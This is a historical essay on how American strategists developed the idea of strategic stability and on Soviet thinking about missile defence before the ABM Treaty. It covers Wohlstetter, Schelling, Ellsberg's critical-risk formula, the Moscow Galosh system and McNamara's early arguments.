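# How the United States and the Soviet Union came to limit missile defence, and whether the United States and China can agree on what makes AI competition stable

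## What strategic stability means and how American strategists arrived at it, 1954–1961

Strategic stability is a condition in which armed rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race each other in building weapons. American analysts developed the idea in the second half of the 1950s, with nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union in mind, and some of them concluded that a country can make nuclear war more likely by defending its own cities. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Five years later Kosygin's government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both countries' missile defences small, in line with McNamara's argument. Soviet leaders may have come to share the American view of what causes nuclear war, or they may have wanted the treaty for reasons of their own.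 The two explanations offer different lessons for later rivals, and choosing between them starts with understanding what the Americans meant by stability.

### Basic terms

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then coasts to its target. An intercontinental one takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. Before such missiles entered service, around 1960, both countries relied on bombers. An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is an interceptor that destroys incoming warheads; the term also refers to a whole system of interceptors and radars. By the end of the 1960s engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at its own target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, let an attacker overwhelm a defence cheaply.

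Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by making the consequences too painful. Deterring a nuclear attack depends on which side could still fire its weapons afterwards. A country has a first-strike capability if it can destroy so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the retaliation would be tolerable. It has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. McNamara later turned this requirement into a planning figure and called it assured destruction. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can destroy the other's society and neither can prevent it. Damage limitation means reducing the harm a nuclear war would do to one's own country, either with defences or by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched. Missile defence is disputed because anything that limits the damage to one country also weakens the other's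 second strike.

### Bombers on the ground

In books published in 1946, Bernard Brodie and William Borden made opposite predictions about how atomic bombs would be used. Brodie expected them to be dropped on cities, and thought the certainty of retaliation would make any victory worthless. Borden expected them to be dropped on air bases, because a side that had destroyed the enemy's bombers could attack the cities later. Michael Gerson recounts this history in *Strategic Stability* (2013), which he edited with Colby. He finds the central problem of stability in Borden's argument and one of its remedies in Brodie's.

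In the early 1950s a team led by Albert Wohlstetter at the RAND Corporation, a research institute under contract to the US Air Force, found that the American bomber force had the problem Borden had described. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, planned to fly them to overseas bases in a crisis and to fuel and arm them there. Many of the bases lay within Soviet reach, and ground crews parked the aircraft close together, near the fuel tanks. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers that SAC would send abroad. According to Gerson, the Soviet Union had about 120 atomic bombs in 1953 and the United States had 1,169. Even with nearly ten times as many bombs, the United States might therefore have been unable to retaliate.

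Protecting the force would take years and a lot of money. In the meantime, SAC planned to strike first if the Soviet Union seemed about to attack. President Eisenhower accepted this openly in meetings with his advisers. But the same reasoning applied in Moscow, and a few people noticed early. In February 1954 Wohlstetter and his colleague Fred Hoffman wrote that a fragile American force would make both countries trigger-happy, and Brodie made the same point that year by comparing the situation to a gunfight in a Western. Hardly anyone read either piece, because RAND restricted the first to its own staff and Brodie's appeared in a publication with a small circulation.

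A panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported to Eisenhower in February 1955 on the threat of surprise attack. It forecast that by the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union would each be able to destroy the other, no matter which struck first. Later strategists regarded this condition as the mark of stability, but the panel called it a period of "instability" that was "fraught with danger". It urged the government to delay this period as long as possible and then find a way out of it.

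The measures that made bombers less vulnerable also raised the risk of accidental war. By October 1957 SAC was putting up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert, so crews would respond to false alarms as well as real ones. SAC adopted a safeguard Wohlstetter had proposed, under which bombers would fly to a set point and continue only if they received a further order. In April 1958, when SAC's commander explained the procedure to the National Security Council, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for an attack and launch their own weapons. That same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly described the same danger, with two bomber fleets, both launched by mistake, meeting over the Arctic and each concluding that war had begun. Gromyko was protesting against American flights, so he had a motive for saying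 this, but Wohlstetter (1959), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, advised against dismissing the Soviet charges as mere psychological warfare, since the accident problem was real.

### Schelling's two models

Thomas Schelling, an economist on leave from Yale, was in London that spring, writing a paper on how such a war could start. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) asks whether two rational opponents can frighten each other into a war that neither wants. It opens with a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

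Schelling first tried to capture this with game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each player's best move depends on what the other does. Each of his two players could attack or hold back. Peace was the best result for both, and striking first was better than being struck. He also gave each player a small probability of attacking against its own better judgment, and hoped to show that the two probabilities would drive each other upward. Instead, neither player attacked until the probabilities passed certain critical values, and then both attacked at once. The historian Benjamin Wilson (2019) shows in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that Schelling abandoned the game halfway through his paper and built a different model.

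The second model is about warning systems. A radar can err by taking an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or by taking a seagull for an attacking aircraft. Tuning it to catch every real attack produces more false alarms, and so raises the chance of a mistaken "retaliation". Each side in the model watches the other's probability of mistaken attack and keeps adjusting its own. Suppose that when side C's probability rises by one point, side R raises its own by *a* points, and that when R's rises by one point, C responds with *b*. Schelling's condition for a stable equilibrium is that the product *ab* be less than 1. A scare that adds one point to R's probability then adds 1/(1 − *ab*) points once all the reactions have played out. If *a* and *b* are both one half, the total is about 1.3 points and the scare dies away. At 0.9 each it is more than 5. At 1 or above the fears feed on each other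 without limit. (The values are an illustration; the condition is Schelling's.)

Wilson's main finding is that this algebra came from the macroeconomics of John Maynard Keynes's school, in which Schelling had trained in the 1940s. Commentators have long called Schelling a game theorist, and his Nobel prize cited game theory. As a macroeconomist, he had built models in which national income and total spending respond to each other. An increase in spending raises income, which raises spending again, and the "multiplier" gives the total effect. The multiplier formula has the same form as the algebra of the arms confrontation, and the test of whether the system settles is also the same. In 1946 Schelling had written of economic systems that were either stable or "explosive". In 1958 he described the arms confrontation as "a simple dynamic 'multiplier' system, stable or explosive", depending on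 its parameters.

The match of technique and vocabulary is close enough to be convincing, but Schelling took one assumption, that each side treats the other's current behaviour as fixed, from an older model of competition between two firms. He also never recognised the link to Keynes in print or in his correspondence with Wilson. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, takes a different approach and also concludes that Schelling's main insights depended on seeing the limits of game theory.

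According to Wilson, Schelling brought the idea of stability to nuclear weapons from economics, and nobody deduced it from the facts of the weapons themselves. Economists took for granted that the economy recovers from shocks. Schelling set out the condition under which a confrontation will settle down, but that condition alone could not show whether the American-Soviet confrontation would. In 1958 he had no data on how sharply Soviet commanders reacted to American alerts.

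### How protected weapons became "stabilising"

Schelling's first paper had little to do with protecting weapons. It drew no line between first and second strikes, and it suggested that both sides might give up their warning systems, which would have horrified the analysts at RAND. Wohlstetter had argued for years that bombers needed protection, but he had not described the problem in terms of equilibrium. Wilson found evidence in Wohlstetter's papers that the two ideas came together in 1958. The word "stability" appeared in Wohlstetter's lecture notes that May, a month after Schelling's draft reached RAND. In September, while revising a typescript, he pencilled in that the balance was "unstable", crossed the word out, and wrote that it took great ingenuity to devise a "stable equilibrium".

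That typescript became "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. It argued that deterrence requires weapons that can strike back after an attack, so two nuclear arsenals do not automatically cancel each other out. Wohlstetter attributed the opposite view to Winston Churchill and to nearly every American writer on the subject. He listed six requirements for a second strike. The force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. It must survive the attack, and its commanders must be able to decide and get the order through. The aircraft or missiles must then reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences, and destroy their targets in spite of shelters. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons might destroy half of an unsheltered city of 900,000 people, that good blast shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about sixty, and that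 deep rock shelters might raise it above a thousand.

"The Delicate Balance of Terror" has only one paragraph, near the end, on what happens when both sides' forces are vulnerable. Wohlstetter compared this situation to a gun duel in which shooting first is the only way to come out alive. He argued that the pressure to strike first disappears if the aggressor is sure to suffer catastrophic damage too, and that a protected force also gives each side reason to guard against accidents. He still called for active and passive defences to limit the catastrophe if deterrence failed, and thought a shelter programme might make the difference between 50 million and 120 million survivors. Others later made the case against defending populations.

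A failed diplomatic conference brought these ideas to officials' attention. In July 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold a conference of experts on preventing surprise attack, and five Western and five Eastern countries met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December. The Americans wanted a technical discussion of how to inspect weapons. The Soviet delegation replied that inspection would at best give warning of an attack, and that preventing one meant removing its sources. It proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The conference ended without agreement because the Americans thought the danger lay in the characteristics of weapons, while the Soviets thought it lay in where armies stood and in the unsettled question of Germany.

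In Washington, though, the preparations mattered more than the meeting. In August 1958 a government working group wrote of "stability, i.e., freedom from the threat of surprise attack" and tied it to the vulnerability of all retaliatory forces, including Soviet ones. Wohlstetter's draft circulated among the participants. Schelling, by then at RAND, learned about second strikes from it. In a new paper that December, he now said that the situation is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first.

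He also sorted weapons by this test. A weapon is "good" if it can only hurt people and cannot touch the other side's striking force, and "bad" if it can exploit the advantage of going first, which tempts its owner to strike. Contrary to ordinary moral intuition, a missile that can hit only a city therefore counts as good, while one accurate enough to hit a missile silo counts as bad. City defences also look suspect, because they weaken the weapons on which stability rests.

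The idea spread partly because it helped the US Navy compete with the Air Force for money. The Navy was building submarines that no enemy could find, to carry Polaris missiles. Its chief, Admiral Arleigh Burke, made the case for buying them in 1958 and 1959 by clearly stating the logic of stability. He argued that invulnerable missiles would give leaders "time to think" in a crisis and remove the pressure to fire first.

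By 1960 Schelling was applying the idea to negotiation. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005) argued that a country could serve its own military interests by cooperating with its enemies, because each gains when the other feels less need to strike. A summer study group at MIT took up this argument, and Schelling and Morton Halperin drew on its discussions to write *Strategy and Arms Control*, published early in 1961. According to its first sentence, the most mischievous feature of modern weapons is the advantage they may give to whoever starts the war. Arms control had usually meant disarmament, but Schelling and Halperin used the term for any arrangement, with more weapons or fewer, that reduced the incentive to strike first. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026), copies of the book reached members of the incoming Kennedy administration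 within weeks of the inauguration.

### Who had the idea first

Scholars still disagree about who deserves credit for the idea. Gavin mentions that he, Wilson and three other scholars spent a week in February 2021 discussing the claims of Brodie, Wohlstetter and Schelling by email. The political scientist Robert Jervis held that Schelling built on Wohlstetter's reasoning. Schelling remembered it that way too, and in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume he described the opening of his 1961 book as "simply Wohlstetter's point". Wilson objects that Schelling's surprise-attack paper came several months before Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror". Gerson thinks that no single person deserves the credit.

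American strategists developed the idea of strategic stability in parts. In 1954, well before Schelling took up the subject, Brodie and, separately, Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote that vulnerable forces make both sides trigger-happy. In the spring of 1958, Schelling described deterrence as an equilibrium that can absorb shocks. The claim that protected second-strike forces *produce* that equilibrium appeared that autumn, first in Wohlstetter's revisions and then in Schelling's December paper. The word "stable" was already in use but had no fixed meaning. In 1956 the physicist C. W. Sherwin had used "truly stable" for a world in which one's own cities and forces were safe while the adversary's were exposed, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning RAND settled on.

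### The threshold for striking first

Schelling's logic shows why a fearful government might attack without wanting war, and why defences entered the argument. The figures in this example are invented, not his. Suppose a country loses 0 if there is peace, 100 if it is struck first, and 40 if it strikes first, because some enemy weapons would survive and hit back. If the country thinks there is a chance *q* of being attacked, its expected loss from waiting is 100*q*. Striking therefore looks better once the government puts that chance above 40 percent.

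| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's forces are vulnerable | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| The rival's forces can survive an attack | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| The rival's forces are vulnerable, and a defence stops a weakened retaliation | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| The same, but the defence also halves the damage from a full attack | 20 | 50 | 40% |

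In the second row, the *rival's* weapons are safer from attack, which makes the country's own government more patient. Each side should therefore want the other's retaliatory force to survive. The third row gives the argument against missile defence. A defence that a full attack would overwhelm might still stop the few missiles left after a successful first strike. It therefore helps its owner only if the owner strikes first, and it halves the level of fear at which striking first makes sense. The rival can work this out too, and becomes more nervous as a result.

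The fourth row shows how much the American argument depends on that assumption. If the defence also works against a full attack, the threshold returns to 40 percent and the country is better off in either kind of war. A government that expected its defences to work well, or expected the enemy to attack whatever happened, would have no reason to be persuaded by the argument.

In December 1960 Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, gave the general formula for the threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960). He called it the "critical risk": the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck. He applied it to the American plan to base medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles sat in the open and took a long time to fire, so a Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them. They would therefore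 add little to retaliation, but a good deal to an American first strike. On Ellsberg's analysis the plan lowered the critical risk for both countries, although its supporters thought it strengthened deterrence. He offered the formula as a way of asking better questions about such choices and did not claim that it settled them.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, made the same point without algebra. To deter a calm opponent, a country only has to make starting a war look worse than peace. A frightened opponent is harder to deter, because starting a war must also look worse to him than waiting and risking the attack he expects.

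### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

All of this concerns crisis stability, which means that neither side feels pressure to attack first when war seems close. In the 1950s, "stability" on its own nearly always meant this. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressure to build more weapons because the other is building them. A weapon can strengthen one kind of stability while weakening the other.

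Missile numbers are the standard example of how crisis stability can conflict with restraining an arms race. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that concern about surprise attack can favour having more missiles, whereas a supporter of disarmament would want fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack if it is to deter one, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy can cut them to 100 by firing 200. If it has 400, the enemy must fire 800, and if it has 800, the enemy must fire 2,400. More missiles therefore improve crisis stability by making a first strike less feasible, but they also give the enemy a reason to build thousands more. A treaty that held both sides to 200 would calm the arms race but leave each side close to being vulnerable to a successful first strike.

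MIRVs do badly by both standards. If each missile carries one warhead with an even chance of destroying its target, an attacker uses two missiles, on average, for each one it destroys. With six such warheads per missile, it destroys three for each one it uses, so striking first gives an advantage, and the other side has a strong reason to add warheads of its own. Submarine missiles like Polaris did reasonably well by both standards because they were at first too inaccurate to threaten silos and were too well hidden to be targets.

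### What the idea left out

American strategists assumed that Soviet leaders would see the problem as they did. Gerson calls this a kind of mirror-imaging and says it rested on little or no evidence. He also notes that it was odd for people who described the Soviet Union as uniquely aggressive and ideological to assume that it would reason about the bomb as Americans did.

Gavin goes further, objecting that the theory locates the danger in military technology, while the wars its proponents had in mind arose from politics. Pearl Harbor surprised American commanders tactically, but it followed months of American demands on Japan that both governments knew might well lead to war. Gavin also points out that the United States had reasons not to want too much stability. It had promised to defend Western Europe against larger Soviet armies by using nuclear weapons first if necessary, and a president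 who accepted that Soviet retaliation would destroy American cities could not easily make that promise believable. Schelling was drawn to both aims. In July 1961, months after *Strategy and Arms Control* came out, he advised President Kennedy to exploit instability: any nuclear weapons used in the Berlin crisis should serve to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. American policy contained both aims from the start, so a Soviet observer in the 1960s had good reason to doubt that Washington believed its own doctrine.

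### Shared doctrine and converging interests

Rivals can come to accept the same limit on weapons in two ways. They may have a shared doctrine, a common belief about which weapons and actions make war more or less likely. Or they may have converging interests, each preferring the limit for its own reasons, such as cost, technical weakness or the wish to stop a rival who is ahead. A Soviet leader could have signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 because he thought missile defences made a first strike tempting, or because Soviet interceptors did not work very well and he expected American ones to be better.

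Both explanations predict the signature, so it can't show which is right. Public statements are weak evidence too, because a government that wants an agreement will readily adopt the other side's vocabulary. Private papers are better evidence, especially those in which military planners argue among themselves and have no reason to impress foreigners. If the planners argue that defending cities would make the enemy more likely to strike, that would suggest doctrine, whereas a focus on radar performance and budgets would suggest interest.

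Timing also helps show whether a government was persuaded. One that changes its mind after months of talks with American scientists seems more likely to have been persuaded than one that does so after a failed test or the start of an American programme. The strongest evidence comes from cases where following the doctrine would go against a government's interests. A government that believed the doctrine would show restraint with other weapons that threaten retaliatory forces, including those it was good at building, and would keep to the limit on defences after its own technology improved, whereas one that supported the limit only out of self-interest would drop it when its interests changed. This test applies to Washington as much as to Moscow.

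In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling wrote with no sign of doubt that McNamara "persuaded the Soviets" that missile defences went together with pre-emptive attack. But Gerson says in the first chapter that the relevant Soviet archives were still closed, and that historians could not yet tell whether Soviet leaders had thought about vulnerability and surprise attack in these terms.

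## Why Soviet doctrine favoured missile defence, 1960–1966

Soviet officers published a lot about nuclear war in the early 1960s, and the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also obtained some of what they wrote secretly for one another. The officers assumed that the United States would start any war, and they asked how their own country could survive and win it. Missile defence was clearly worth having for that purpose. Very little of their writing deals with Schelling's problem of two frightened governments stumbling into a war that neither wants.

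### A duty to survive

The main public text was *Military Strategy* (1962), which fifteen officers wrote under Marshal Vasily Sokolovskii, a former chief of the General Staff. RAND published a translation, *Soviet Military Strategy*, the next spring. Wolfe (1964), in *Soviet Strategy at the Crossroads*, called the book the most comprehensive Soviet treatment of strategy since 1926. Sokolovskii, Belaev and colleagues (1963) followed Lenin in treating war as a tool of policy, and denied that nuclear weapons had changed this. They rejected a British air marshal's opinion that nuclear war would be "the end of all policies".

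Soviet writers knew the idea of mutual deterrence and described it as a belief held in American and NATO circles. But they asked why Washington was still preparing for a general war if it would destroy both sides. They concluded that the Americans hoped to win by building far more missiles and striking by surprise.

Sokolovskii and his co-authors found support in American strategic writing for their view that the United States might strike first. They took Brodie for an advocate of preventive war, although, as RAND's editors pointed out, he had set out the case for it in order to reject it. They noted that Strategic Air Command's fifteen-minute alert would help it to launch a surprise attack as well as to survive one. They also quoted a 1959 report to the US Senate, which said that shorter warning times and the lack of any means to stop a missile in flight had together "gravely increased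 the temptation to strike first". They presented this as an open call for an American first strike. It can also be read as an argument for missile defences, since it says that the lack of them added to the temptation to attack.

Lambeth (1986), in *The Soviet Union and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, traced Soviet interest in defence to a belief that the Communist Party had to do what it could to bring the country through a nuclear war, however poor the odds. Lambeth was writing for the US Air Force during the argument over President Reagan's missile defence plan and wanted to show that Soviet objections to it were hollow, but his quotations support him on this point. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union until October 1964, wrote in his memoirs of a duty to "do everything possible to survive the war and to achieve victory".

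Since 1954 this duty had belonged to a separate branch of the armed forces, the PVO Strany (Anti-Air Defence of the Country). Its commander ranked with the heads of the navy, the air force and the missile forces. By late 1967 it had about 3,470 interceptor aircraft and 1,000 radar sites, according to the American intelligence estimate *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1967). The analysts thought that the Soviet Union spent about as much on strategic defence as on strategic attack, and more on defence than the United States did.

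Attack still came first in Soviet plans. Lambeth explains that the rocket forces had the main job of limiting damage, by destroying American weapons before launch, while the defences would deal with what was left. In the third edition of *Military Strategy* (1968), Sokolovskii conceded that some enemy aircraft and missiles would probably escape. American theorists worried about this combination of attack and defence.

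Soviet doctrine was not settled. CIA analysts, in *Soviet Military Thought on Future War* (1962), described it as fluid, and Wolfe (1963), in *A first reaction to the new Soviet book "Military strategy"*, saw Sokolovskii's book as a temporary balance between rival schools. A year later Wolfe found real doubt among Soviet leaders about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. Khrushchev had said that such a war might cause 700 to 800 million casualties. These doubts did little to weaken the case for defences, because a leader who doubted that victory was possible could still want to save as many people as he could.

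### A secret article on missile defence

The Soviet defence ministry published its journal *Military Thought* in three versions, the most secret of which went only to army commanders and more senior officers. In December 1961 that version went to press with "The Fundamentals of Antimissile Defense", by Colonel-General I. Podgornyy. The CIA obtained it through an agent and circulated a translation in August 1962.

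Podgornyy called a reliable missile defence one of the most important conditions for fighting a modern war successfully. He used the American Nike-Zeus project to explain how one would work. A long-range radar detects the incoming missile, and a second radar picks out the warhead from any decoys. Other radars track the warhead and the interceptor while a computer works out where the two should meet. The defenders have ten to fifteen minutes at most, so machines must do nearly everything.

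He openly acknowledged that an attacker could add decoys or jamming transmitters, coat the warhead with radar-absorbing material, or fire on a lower path that shortens the warning. Interception also had to happen at least 40 to 50 kilometres up, and 80 for the largest warheads, or the explosion would harm the people below. The CIA's *Preliminary Comments on an Article* noted that this requirement would make decoys harder to identify. Air slows light decoys more than heavy warheads, but a defender who must fire above the atmosphere cannot wait for that difference to appear.

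Podgornyy expected the Americans to answer a Soviet defence with decoys and jamming. He did not consider whether it would make them quicker to fire in a crisis or lead them to build more missiles. This is only one article, by an officer with an obvious interest in his subject, but it does not mention the American argument, even to refute it.

### What Soviet leaders claimed

In February 1967 the CIA compiled *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems*, which lists 126 public statements since January 1960 and includes notes of private conversations. In 1960 Soviet leaders said that no defence against ballistic missiles existed. That January the defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, wrote that a ballistic missile "will inevitably reach its target".

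The official Soviet line changed in September 1961, when Khrushchev told the *New York Times* that he was very satisfied with the engineers who had produced the means of combating missiles. In October Malinovsky told the party congress that the problem of destroying missiles in flight "has also been successfully solved", and other officers repeated the phrase for years. In July 1962 Khrushchev boasted of interceptors that could hit a fly in space. Sokolovskii was more careful that year, writing that engineers had found a solution in principle but that missiles fired in large numbers were still practically invulnerable.

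In November 1963 the Soviet army drove a large new missile, which NATO called Griffon, through Red Square, and radio announcers said it could destroy any modern means of air or space attack. Ten days later Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, wrote that existing defences could not stop a nuclear missile attack, because missiles flew too fast and defenders could not easily tell a warhead from a decoy. Krylov was praising his own weapons, but his reasons also applied to Soviet defences against American missiles.

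In June 1964 Soviet delegates to a joint disarmament study group told their American counterparts that their government was firmly committed to missile defence, and that "the defense can catch up with the offense". A bigger interceptor, Galosh, appeared in that November's parade. Claims in 1965 were much the same. In April 1966 Malinovsky told the next party congress that Soviet defences could reliably destroy any aircraft and "many" missiles. Earlier boasts had been about "any" missile. Other officers soon adopted the weaker wording, but in May the deputy commander of Moscow's air defences still claimed that they reliably protected the entire country.

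Soviet officers made more modest claims in private. In January 1967 General Pavel Batov, a former deputy defence minister, told the American army attaché in Moscow that no ABM system gives complete protection, but that it makes the enemy's task harder and guarantees that part of the Soviet retaliatory force will survive. He added that the high command unanimously thought the system essential and had recommended deployment three or four years earlier. Later that month the attaché asked a Major General Chernyshev about an agreement to limit ABMs. Chernyshev thought an agreement was hardly possible because deployment was already well advanced. When the attaché suggested that Griffon was really an anti-aircraft missile, Chernyshev replied that "sometimes it pays to be cunning".

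The CIA warned that such public claims served propaganda, and that Soviet officers who misled attachés had always exaggerated. The speeches are therefore weak evidence of what the interceptors could do, but they show that the government had publicly committed itself to missile defence, which would make a reversal awkward. Malinovsky's retreat to "many" suggests that someone had lowered his estimate, though it could also reflect a decision to boast less. Batov's remarks are more credible because he claimed so little, but he knew that Washington was seeking talks on ABMs and would hear what he said.

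None of the 126 public statements treats a Soviet missile defence as a danger to peace. Because the press was controlled, this shows only what the official line was. It is stronger evidence of Soviet thinking when read with Podgornyy's article, which was not expected to reach a foreign audience.

### What the Soviet Union built

Malinovsky's claim that the problem was "solved" had a real success behind it. On 4 March 1961, at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan, an interceptor destroyed a Soviet ballistic missile at about 80,000 feet (24 kilometres). *Pravda Told the Truth* (Tigay, 2012) describes a direct collision, while other accounts say the interceptor burst and scattered metal fragments in the missile's path. The test stopped a single missile that the Soviet Union had fired itself, at a height that Podgornyy would have thought too low for a nuclear warhead. According to Tigay,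 it convinced the leadership to expand the programme, which the marshals and their allies in the arms industry had lobbied for.

The system that followed was meant to defend Moscow, and American analysts worked out its parts from the outside. Hen House radars in the north-west of the country would give the first warning of missiles from the United States. A second large radar, Dog House, stood southwest of the capital and would sort and track the targets. Six sites lay in a ring about 80 kilometres from the centre of Moscow, each with sixteen launchers and two sets of guidance radars, for a total of 96 launchers. They would fire Galosh missiles with a range of up to 550 kilometres, probably using nuclear explosions to destroy the incoming warheads. Some accounts of the original plan give as many as 128 launchers, but Soviet planners later cut the number. At the end of 1967 the analysts expected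 the system to start partial operation in 1968 and to be complete around 1971.

They also listed its weaknesses. The big radars did not cover every direction from which American submarines could fire. Reloading a launcher would take about half an hour, so an attacker could use up the interceptors. No part of the system could withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, and the Hen House radars were especially exposed. On the generous assumption that each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of destroying a warhead, the first 96 would stop about 48, and every warhead after that would get through until the crews had reloaded.

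The Americans argued far more about another system, which they named after Tallinn, the Estonian capital. By late 1967 they had identified more than 40 of its complexes, and they expected 100 to 125 by the early 1970s. Most complexes had eighteen launchers, so the full system would have roughly 2,000. If these could stop ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union was building a national defence far larger than the one around Moscow.

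The majority judged that the Tallinn missiles were meant to shoot down fast aircraft and the missiles they carry. The Navy's intelligence chief agreed that they had negligible value against ballistic missiles. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency thought an ABM role unlikely but said that the evidence could not exclude one. The Army's representative believed that many of the sites could already intercept ballistic missiles with help from the Hen House radars. The Air Force's representative believed that the system had probably been designed to intercept ballistic missiles and didn't need the radars' help. Most later accounts side with the majority. But even if the Soviet Union had built only an air defence, it had given cautious American planners a reason to prepare for a missile defence.

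### Fewer missiles than the Americans

Soviet planners had reason to worry about their ability to retaliate. Khrushchev had claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but by the autumn of 1961 American officials were saying publicly that the balance favoured the United States. Podgornyy wrote that the Americans had built 65 launching sites for intercontinental missiles and planned to have 860 by 1965. He also counted 90 sites for shorter-range missiles in Britain and Italy, 15 nearly finished in Turkey, and five submarines on patrol with Polaris missiles.

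He was nearly right. By the autumn of 1966 the United States had more than 900 intercontinental launchers, and the Soviet Union had about 340 by American count. Suppose that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target. If the United States fired first, with two missiles at every Soviet launcher, it could expect about 85 launchers to survive and would still have over 200 missiles of its own. If the Soviet Union fired all 340 of its missiles first, it could expect to destroy about 170 American launchers, leaving the United States more than 700 missiles to fire back. This leaves out submarines and bombers, but the United States was ahead in those too.

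Defences were one way to make up for this. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), which the State Department later published, judged that Moscow did not expect to overtake the United States in missiles but would not accept inferiority. It suggested that Moscow might see a solution in combining missile defences with a smaller but very effective striking force, and that the defences might become its largest new military programme. On this reading, the Soviet Union had a practical interest in ABMs as well as a doctrine that favoured them.

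### Talensky's argument

Major General Nikolai Talensky made the best-known public case for missile defence in "Anti-Missile Systems and Disarmament", which a Soviet foreign affairs journal published in October 1964. He argued that new weapons had often done the most damage at first because the means of stopping them came later, and he expected missiles to follow the same pattern. He also argued that an effective defence only adds to a peaceful country's security, so only a government with aggressive plans would object to it. He considered it far too uncertain to rely on deterrence alone, because a country that does so depends on "the good will and designs of the other side". He concluded that a peaceful state should have defences as well as missiles. Kosygin made a similar argument in 1967.

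The historical argument is the weakest. In the Second World War, an air defence that shot down one bomber in ten could wear out an attacker over a few weeks, because the same crews had to fly repeated raids. A defence against nuclear missiles has to stop nearly all of them the first time.

Whether a missile defence is peaceful depends on which country owns it. In the earlier example, a defence that could stop only a weakened retaliation lowered the threshold for striking first from 40 percent to 20. But a country that has ruled out striking first has no threshold to lower. If its defence also works against a full attack, it loses less if war comes and gives nobody cause for fear. Talensky assumed that the Soviet Union was such a country. The Americans had no way to check this, so to accept his argument they would have had to trust in Soviet good will, even though he refused to let Soviet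 security depend on American good will.

Talensky was also wrong to say that deterrence depends on good will. A second-strike force is meant to deter even an enemy with the worst intentions, but the enemy must control his own weapons and believe that retaliation is certain. If either condition fails, Talensky's case is much stronger.

The case for defence is clearest when a missile is launched by accident. Nobody has decided to fire it, so no threat can prevent it, but three interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting it, would stop it seven times out of eight. Defences that would be hopeless against a large attack can also handle a small one. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, used this point at the United Nations in September 1962, when he proposed that if both sides gave up most of their nuclear missiles, each should keep a limited number of interceptors in case the other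 had hidden some missiles.

Talensky's argument was also stronger for the side with fewer missiles. A government that might have only 85 left after an attack could not be sure that fear of retaliation would restrain its enemy. If defences saved more of those missiles, as Batov said they would, the United States would face heavier retaliation if it struck first. In the example, its threshold for striking first would rise from 40 percent towards 90, so by American reasoning such a defence makes war less likely. But the Galosh launchers stood around a city, Moscow. Rear Admiral E. B. Fluckey, the American navy's intelligence chief, thought they might still serve retaliation by keeping the command centre there intact long enough to order it. Any defence that did this would also protect several million civilians, and an American planner could not tell which purpose came first.

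In 1966, more than 700 American missiles would have survived a Soviet first strike. That was far too many for the Moscow system's 96 interceptors, so the system gave Soviet leaders little reason to attack. The United States, however, could hope to destroy enough Soviet missiles in a first strike that a good defence might stop the rest. The Soviet Union therefore had much more to fear from an American ABM system than the United States had from the Soviet one.

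## McNamara's case against missile defence, 1964–1967

McNamara argued against building an American missile defence because he expected Soviet leaders to fear it and respond. He told President Lyndon Johnson that they would add missiles until they could again kill about as many Americans as before. Both countries would then have spent tens of billions of dollars to end up where they started. His argument was about arms-race stability. Schelling's worry about surprise attack plays almost no part in McNamara's 1966 papers on missile defence.

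### From damage limitation to assured destruction

In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, a 1986 interview, McNamara recalled that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads in 1961 and the Soviet Union about 300. With that lead, limiting the damage to the United States in a nuclear war looked possible. In 1962 he publicly suggested that if such a war came, both sides should fire only at military targets. His department also studied shelters, air defences and ABMs. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* cites a statement of January 1964 in which he still wanted American forces to be able both to destroy the Soviet Union and China as societies and to limit damage at home by destroying their capacity to wage war.

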